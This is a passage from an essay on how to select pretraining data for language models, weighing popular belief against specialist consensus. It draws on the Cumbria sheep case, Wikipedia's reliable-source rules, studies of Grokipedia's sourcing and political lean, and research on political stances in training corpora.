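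Wynne's account suggests how this can happen without open contempt. The farmers had learned their craft by word of mouth and apprenticeship, and nobody had written it down. The scientists recognised only documents, measurements and standard procedures as knowledge, so they didn't recognise what the farmers knew. When the farmers later claimed compensation, officials demanded dates, forms and signatures.

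This weakness is worse in pretraining, because a model learns only from recorded text. If no farmer wrote down a warning about fences, no filter setting can recover it. When such knowledge does reach the web, it is probably in the informal prose that filters such as FineWeb-Edu's mostly reject.

One objection to including more people is that it also includes more mistakes. The farmers who were right about valley grass had neighbours who blamed the steam from Sellafield's cooling towers. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review of a book that seems to take Wynne's study as its model, describes interviews in which local people had great difficulty understanding science and rarely knew where to find reliable information.

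The objection is strong against a rule that gives all opinions equal weight, but correcting epistemic injustice doesn't require that rule. A person suffers epistemic injustice when others give their word less weight than its reliability deserves. Correcting it would mean listening to the farmers about grazing and checking what they thought about steam. A developer who only adds more forum pages to a mixture can't make that distinction, and would expose the model to more of both kinds of claim.

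### How often official views would have to fail

The official forecast for Cumbria lagged behind the evidence. Contamination stayed high all summer, yet the scientists went on expecting it to fall soon. Some farmers followed the scientists' advice to keep their sheep and lost their compensation because they hadn't sold in time. Whether people should defer less to official experts depends on how often such failures happen.

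The case for deferring to a specialist is that if they are right more often than you are, replacing their answer with your own will usually make you less accurate. The philosopher Mizrahi holds that an expert's judgement is evidence only if experts are significantly more likely to be right than novices.

When official specialists and popular belief disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one side is right. The public is therefore the better guide only if the specialists are wrong on more than half of such questions. A much lower error rate still justifies less confidence in the specialists. If they are wrong on one such question in 20, a model should be about 95% sure of their answer, not 99.9%.

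People can do better than either rule if they can recognise the cases where specialists are likely to be wrong. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, suggests four reasons to reconsider deferring to an AI system that is usually reliable, and they apply just as well to human specialists:

- The question is outside the area where the authority has proved reliable.
- The authority shows bias or repeated errors.
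- A comparably reliable authority disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the authority probably didn't consider.

At least three of these applied in Cumbria. The scientists used a clay-soil model for peat, their forecasts kept failing, and the farmers knew things about grazing that the scientists had not considered.

Suppose warning signs appear in a share h of the cases where the specialists are wrong, and in a share a of the cases where they are right. Switching sides whenever the signs appear improves accuracy if

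**q > a ÷ (a + h)**

| Signs appear when specialists are wrong (h) | Signs appear when specialists are right (a) | Share of failures needed (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 5% | 6% |

Useless signs leave the threshold at a 50% failure rate, but good ones lower it to 6%. These figures are invented and based on the assumption that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. The threshold would be lower if wrongly trusting a forecast would ruin a farm and wrongly doubting it would cause a week's delay.

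One famous failure is not enough to estimate q, because sociologists rarely study forecasts that come true. The rate presumably also varies a great deal. It should be higher for a forecast made within weeks of an unprecedented accident than for a conclusion that has held up in 23 blinded studies. A developer would therefore have better reason to reduce the weight of early official statements about an emergency than that of medical journals in general.

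### Questions of fact and questions of value

How much caesium a lamb contains is a factual question. Whether the government should risk ruining hill farms to reduce a small danger to people who eat lamb is partly a question of value, and knowing more chemistry doesn't settle it. The caesium limit that determined whether farmers could sell their sheep involved both kinds of question, since someone had to estimate the danger and then decide how much was acceptable.

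Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is an expert on values. Someone who has studied arguments about fairness for years will probably know more of the objections and contradict themselves less often than someone who hasn't. But no later event shows everyone which view of fairness was correct, the way the eclipse in Goldman's example shows whether an astronomer's prediction was correct, so a moral philosopher can't build up the same kind of track record. Credentials are also weaker evidence if they show only that other philosophers approved of the arguments.

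Collins and Evans separate technical questions from political ones. They would give a voice on technical questions to anyone with relevant expertise, certified or not, and on political questions to everyone with a stake in the decision, with scientists taking part as citizens. The sugar trials are evidence on whether sugar makes children hyperactive, but they don't settle whether a school should allow sweets at parties, because that also depends on how much the school cares about teeth, enjoyment and parents' wishes.

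Specialist consensus is a clear aim for a training mixture only on factual questions. On questions of value, a mixture dominated by professionals' writing might reproduce one social group's preferences and make them look like findings.

### Three reasons to include a source

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers a way to keep these purposes apart. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a form of post-training in which people, called annotators, compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators might have:

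- **Extension:** They apply the developers' own judgement to more cases than the developers have time for.
- **Evidence:** They provide information, either about facts or about what a community believes or prefers.
- **Authority:** They have a right to help decide, because they represent the people affected.

Annotators can extend the researchers' own judgment or represent the public, and these roles call for different procedures. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they selected annotators partly by how often the annotators agreed with them. That makes sense for extending the researchers' judgment, but it would defeat the purpose if the annotators were supposed to represent the public.

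The following table applies these models to pretraining sources, which Coyne did not do. This application is new, and no experiment has tested it.

| Role of the source | Why a developer would include it | How to count repeated claims | How to check the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | It is what the developers would have picked | As often as the developers wish | Compare it with their own choices |
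| Evidence about facts | Its writers are in a good position to know | Only independent support adds weight | Compare it with trials and later outcomes |
| Evidence about beliefs | Its writers are typical of some population | Once per person | Compare it with surveys |
| Authority | Its writers have a right to help decide | By a fair voting rule | Examine how they were chosen |

FineWeb-Edu's filter mainly extends Hugging Face's judgment, because Llama applied the company's written description of an educational page to hundreds of thousands of pages. A parenting forum is useful evidence of what parents believe about sugar, though poor evidence of its effects. A model needs both kinds of knowledge so that it can explain that many people believe sugar makes children hyperactive and that blinded trials don't support this.

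Coyne warns that pursuing two of these aims at once can be self-defeating, and recommends splitting annotation into separate tasks. That is difficult in pretraining because the model learns from forum posts and journal articles through the same loss, whether the text is evidence about sugar or about parents. Labelling each document with its web address might help the model tell the two apart, but experiments have given mixed results.

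Authority is the hardest role to assign to web pages. Coyne argues that annotators could have authority only if developers chose them randomly or representatively and agreed to be bound by their decisions. Common Crawl meets neither condition. People who write more have more influence on it, and quality filters then favour some kinds of writer over others. A view about values therefore gains no democratic legitimacy from being common in a training mixture. Coyne also warns that developers can appear to pass responsibility to annotators while keeping control. A company that defended its model's opinions as "what people say online" would be doing much the same, since it chose which pages to keep and how often to repeat them.

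## Wikipedia and Grokipedia: two rules for choosing reliable sources

A developer who needs a defensible way to choose sources could borrow one from Wikipedia. Its volunteers decide which publications are reliable and give each view space according to its prominence in them, usually without trying to settle who is right. Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, instead has a language model called Grok write the articles and evaluate the evidence itself.

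Wikipedia's rules already affect many models indirectly, because developers train on its articles and have built quality filters using those articles, or the pages they cite, as examples of good text.

### Due weight

Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to cover every significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of how many editors or members of the public hold it. In 2003, co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested a test for this: editors should easily find standard reference works that support a majority view, and easily name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. A view held only by a tiny minority doesn't belong in the encyclopaedia, except perhaps in a side article, even if an editor can prove it is true.

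An editor who followed this rule would set aside thousands of parents' posts about sugar and look for reviews of the trials. The article could cite a survey to report how many people hold the belief, but not as evidence that the belief is true.

Following reliable sources also means repeating their mistakes. While most geologists rejected continental drift, an encyclopaedia with this rule would have presented it as a minority view. In June 1986, it would have reported the official forecast that restrictions on Cumbria's sheep after Chernobyl would last three weeks. The defence of the rule is that volunteers who tried to overrule specialists would make more mistakes than they corrected.

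Leaving out tiny minority views is a bigger problem for models than for readers. Wikipedia's article on the Earth doesn't mention that a few people still think it is flat, so a model can't learn from that article why they are wrong. Obscure myths, such as magnets relieving arthritis, already have few rebuttals in training corpora, and an encyclopaedia that omits the myths won't add many. Articles about fringe theories partly make up for this, because the policy requires them to explain how experts have responded.

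### Medical sources and rated outlets

Wikipedia has a stricter guideline for medical claims. It favours systematic reviews, medical textbooks and guidance from major health bodies, and discourages editors from relying on single experiments or news reports. Under this guideline, the 1995 meta-analysis on sugar is a better source than any one of the studies it pooled.

But the guideline also advises editors to look for reviews from roughly the past five years, with exceptions for subjects with few reviews. That advice could favour Panayotova and Hachmeriyan's 2026 review of sugary diets and ADHD. An editor who read that review carelessly could make the popular belief look better supported than it is, given the results of the blinded trials.

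A separate guideline covers fringe theories, which are ideas that depart substantially from the prevailing view in their field. Editors may describe such an idea but must not make it seem more accepted than it is.

Since 2018, Wikipedia editors have kept a public list of outlets whose reliability they often debate. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) report that it contains 880 domains.

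| Rating | What it means for editors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Normally acceptable | *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* |
| No consensus | Decide case by case | *National Review*, *Salon* |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid | The Federalist, Daily Kos |
| Deprecated | Generally prohibited | *Daily Mail*, Occupy Democrats, Grokipedia |
| Blacklisted | Software blocks new links | Natural News, Healthline |

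Some of these ratings conflict with what training filters select. The *Daily Mail* was the ninth-largest source in the replica of GPT-2's Reddit-linked text, but Wikipedia's editors banned most uses of it in 2017, citing poor fact-checking and fabrication. Healthline is a commercial health site, one of the kinds of source that supplied most endorsements of disputed medical claims in Jia and colleagues' study.

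A rating can apply to one subject or period. Editors consider Fox News generally unreliable on science and politics but not on other subjects. They rate the technology site CNET's articles as reliable if published before October 2020 and unreliable if published from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. A training filter that gives a whole website one score can't make these distinctions.

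The list influences which sources articles cite, but it doesn't keep unreliable ones out of all articles. Baigutanova and colleagues found in 2023 that the median lifespan of a citation fell by more than two-thirds after editors deprecated or blacklisted its source. Yet 21.8% of the Wikipedia articles that Triedman and Mantzarlis examined cited at least one generally unreliable source.

### Knowledge that nobody has published

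A rule based on published sources works badly for people whom few publications cover. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors have repeatedly found that most are men and that a large share live in Europe and North America. Recruiting a wider range of editors would improve the choice of subjects, but the new editors would still have few published sources to cite about these people.

In 2011 Achal Prabhala led a project on oral citations, with funding from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia. The project recorded people in India and South Africa describing local customs, such as traditional games, and used the recordings as sources for Wikipedia articles. Some editors objected that an interview made for an article is original research, which Wikipedia forbids, and that readers can't tell whether the speaker is right.

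That objection is strong for a claim about what causes a disease but weaker for the rules of a village game, since the players are the best authorities on how they play. Wikipedia's editors could not have cited the Cumbrian farmers' warning about fences either until someone like Wynne published it.

The rules also produce different results in different languages. The Persian Wikipedia, for example, relies heavily on Iranian state media. A developer who treats all language editions as equally reliable therefore accepts different judgements about which sources to trust.

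### Claims of political slant

Conservative critics argue that the list of outlets gives Wikipedia a left-wing slant. Editors have deprecated Newsmax, the Daily Caller and other right-wing sites. In 2025 the Media Research Center, a conservative group, called the list a blacklist. A 2017 editorial in *The Times* suggested that editors disliked the *Daily Mail*'s opinions more than its errors.

The criticism matters because editors decide which sources are reliable, and those sources determine how much space each view gets. If editors rated outlets by their politics, the due-weight rule would make the editors' preferences look like a consensus.

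Defenders reply that editors have also given poor ratings to left-wing sites such as Occupy Democrats, and that anyone can read the debates behind a rating. These replies don't prove that the ratings are fair, but an unequal number of poor ratings isn't proof of unfairness either, since outlets on one side might be less accurate. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson describes English Wikipedia's content as distinctly opposed to pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, with a perceived liberal bent, and reports that editors more sympathetic to fringe views became discontented and left. That probably helps Wikipedia reflect specialist consensus on factual questions, but it doesn't show whether its political articles are fair.

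### Grok as author and judge

In June 2025 Musk wrote on X that xAI would use Grok to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. Grokipedia launched four months later. Musk had called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda" and said Grokipedia's goal was the whole truth.

The idea addresses a weakness in Wikipedia's rule, which is that Wikipedia repeats mistakes that reliable publications share. A model that could assess trials and documents directly might correct them. But this helps only if the model is usually right when it disagrees with specialists. Reviewers at *Wired* and *The Verge* found early Grokipedia articles that gave credence to claims specialists reject, including that vaccines cause autism.

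In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026), the founder of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found simpler errors, including an entry that mixed up his career with that of a baseball coach of the same name. But he also credits Grokipedia with finding useful details that Wikipedia lacks.

### Copied articles and different sources

Triedman and Mantzarlis collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly all those available at launch, and compared them with Wikipedia's. Of these, 56% carried a notice that the content was adapted from Wikipedia. Articles with the notice had an average similarity of 0.90 to the originals, measured by comparing embeddings of short passages. The rest averaged 0.77, but some of them were also copies. One, about an Indian power station, repeated Wikipedia's wording, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

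Grokipedia's articles were longer and cited about twice as many sources, but the mix of sources was worse by several measures:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources Wikipedia rates generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources Wikipedia rates generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to sites scoring at least 0.6 out of 1 on outside ratings | 27.4% | 21.3% |
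| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Wikipedia's own list is a biased measure of a rival, but the outside ratings, which combine several expert assessments of news sites, show a difference in the same direction. The last row exaggerates the difference because an article with more citations has more chances to include a bad one. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, a tiny share of tens of millions of citations. Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, though the study was independent of it.

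Studies disagree about whether Wikipedia or Grokipedia relies more on academic sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and only two among Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) reports that the share of citations to scholarly sources was about 2.7 times as large in Wikipedia as in Grokipedia. The second result better reflects overall reliance on research because it covers about 594,000 citations of all kinds, while the top 100 domains account for only 25% to 30% of citations.

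### Political biographies

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), four language models rated articles about members of governments for neutrality, and rated more of Grokipedia's as biased. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, investigated the pattern behind such differences. They used a classifier to estimate whether the author of each sentence supports conservatives or liberals:

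**lean = average probability of supporting conservatives − average probability of supporting liberals**

In February 2026, 89% of 572 Republicans had a more conservative-leaning biography on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, as did 53% of 590 Democrats. The researchers then compared the biographies of 1,022 politicians with scores based on their votes in Congress, which run from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. In November, the difference between the two encyclopaedias was approximately

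**Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score**

A politician with a score of 0.5 moves right by 0.18, and one with −0.5 moves left by 0.05. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favouring a party. Their formula also includes a general shift to the right, since a politician at zero moves right by 0.067 and only those below about −0.3 move left. They found no sign that Grokipedia favoured Republicans more in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money, though they tested only 27 of them.

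None of this shows which encyclopaedia is closer to neutral. The classifier can't reliably distinguish an author who supports a policy from one who describes a politician's support for it.

### How each encyclopaedia corrects errors

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Volunteers | Grok, which xAI controls |
| By what rule | Prominence in reliable sources | Grok's assessment of the evidence |
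| What a reader can do | Edit the article or argue on its discussion page | Suggest a change, which Grok accepts or rejects |
| What outsiders can check | Past versions and debates | A log of suggestions and decisions |

Wikipedia's debates can be slow. In 2024, 120 editors spent two months discussing whether the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, was a reliable source, and gave it different ratings for different subjects. During Grokipedia's first months, Grok typically took about three minutes to decide on a suggestion.

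That speed depended on xAI keeping the system running. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 225,496 suggested edits on 34,519 pages. Grok had accepted 76.5% of the factual corrections before it stopped reviewing suggestions around 24 April. When they wrote in August, 13,002 suggestions were still waiting, including one to add that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June.

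The log was also unreliable. After a mass rewrite in March, it showed some previously accepted changes as rejected, although the new text often included them. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September that Grok had started checking pages and processing suggestions again. Version 0.3 of Grokipedia came out the same day, and the site was still online in December 2026, with about six million articles.

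### Grokipedia as training data

It isn't publicly known whether xAI has carried out Musk's plan to retrain on the rewritten text. In a discussion for Lawfare, DiResta also asked whether Grokipedia is entering training data.

Other companies' assistants do use Grokipedia when they search the web. DiResta and Robertson cite an analysis from March 2026 that found about 356,000 citations of it in AI systems' answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million. These citations show what assistants retrieved while answering, not what their developers trained them on.

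If a web crawl includes Grokipedia, a standard pipeline would probably keep much of it, since quality classifiers tend to score encyclopaedic prose highly whatever its sources. Deduplication might remove copied articles, but it could also keep Grokipedia's copy and delete Wikipedia's original. Rewritten articles would remain as separate documents, so a claim that Grok took from Wikipedia would appear more often in the training data without any additional independent support. If xAI trains Grok on Grokipedia, the training text could also include some of Grok's own mistakes.

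### Political stances in training corpora

The argument over encyclopaedias is part of a wider question about the politics of training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from six open datasets and had two language models label each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They then compared the documents' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, with the stances of models trained on the data.

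| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3, pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3, midtraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2, pretraining) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| The Pile (Pythia, pretraining) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 | 0.66 |
| Example answers (Olmo 3, post-training) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
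| Preferred and rejected answers (Olmo 3, post-training) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 | 0.93 |

Most documents were neutral, usually because they weren't about politics. To measure a dataset's stance on an issue, the researchers used

**stance = (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing)**

This is the support ratio on a different scale. If 75% of the documents that take a side support a policy, the stance is 0.5. For the models, the team used 239 statements from European voting guides and collected 2,160 answers to each, varying the wording and instructions.

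The correlations are high, except for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers. But each correlation covers only eight issues, and the pretraining datasets' stances correlated with one another at an average of 0.96. A model's stances would therefore probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own, so it is hard to tell what the model learned from its own mixture. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that changing the data would change the model.

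The similarity between datasets suggests that different filters mostly preserve the overall political direction of web text. It doesn't show whether that direction is closer to popular belief or to specialist consensus, because many of the issues are partly about values and the study compares left with right, not the public with specialists. The labelling models also missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in tests, so the true imbalance may be larger.

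### The US order on neutral models

The US government has tried to influence models' politics through its purchases. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that set two principles for language models bought by federal agencies. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts.

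The order covers models' answers, not their pretraining mixtures. It also calls for models to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, but it gives no procedure for deciding which information is reliable. A neutral answer about vaccines and autism would reject the link under Wikipedia's rule, but would present the question as open under a rule that gave every popular view equal space.

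A supplier that wanted to change its model's political stances might start with the post-training dataset, which is much smaller than a pretraining corpus and, in Olmo 3's case, more one-sided. But this might not be enough, because Olmo 3's stances already leaned in the same directions before post-training.
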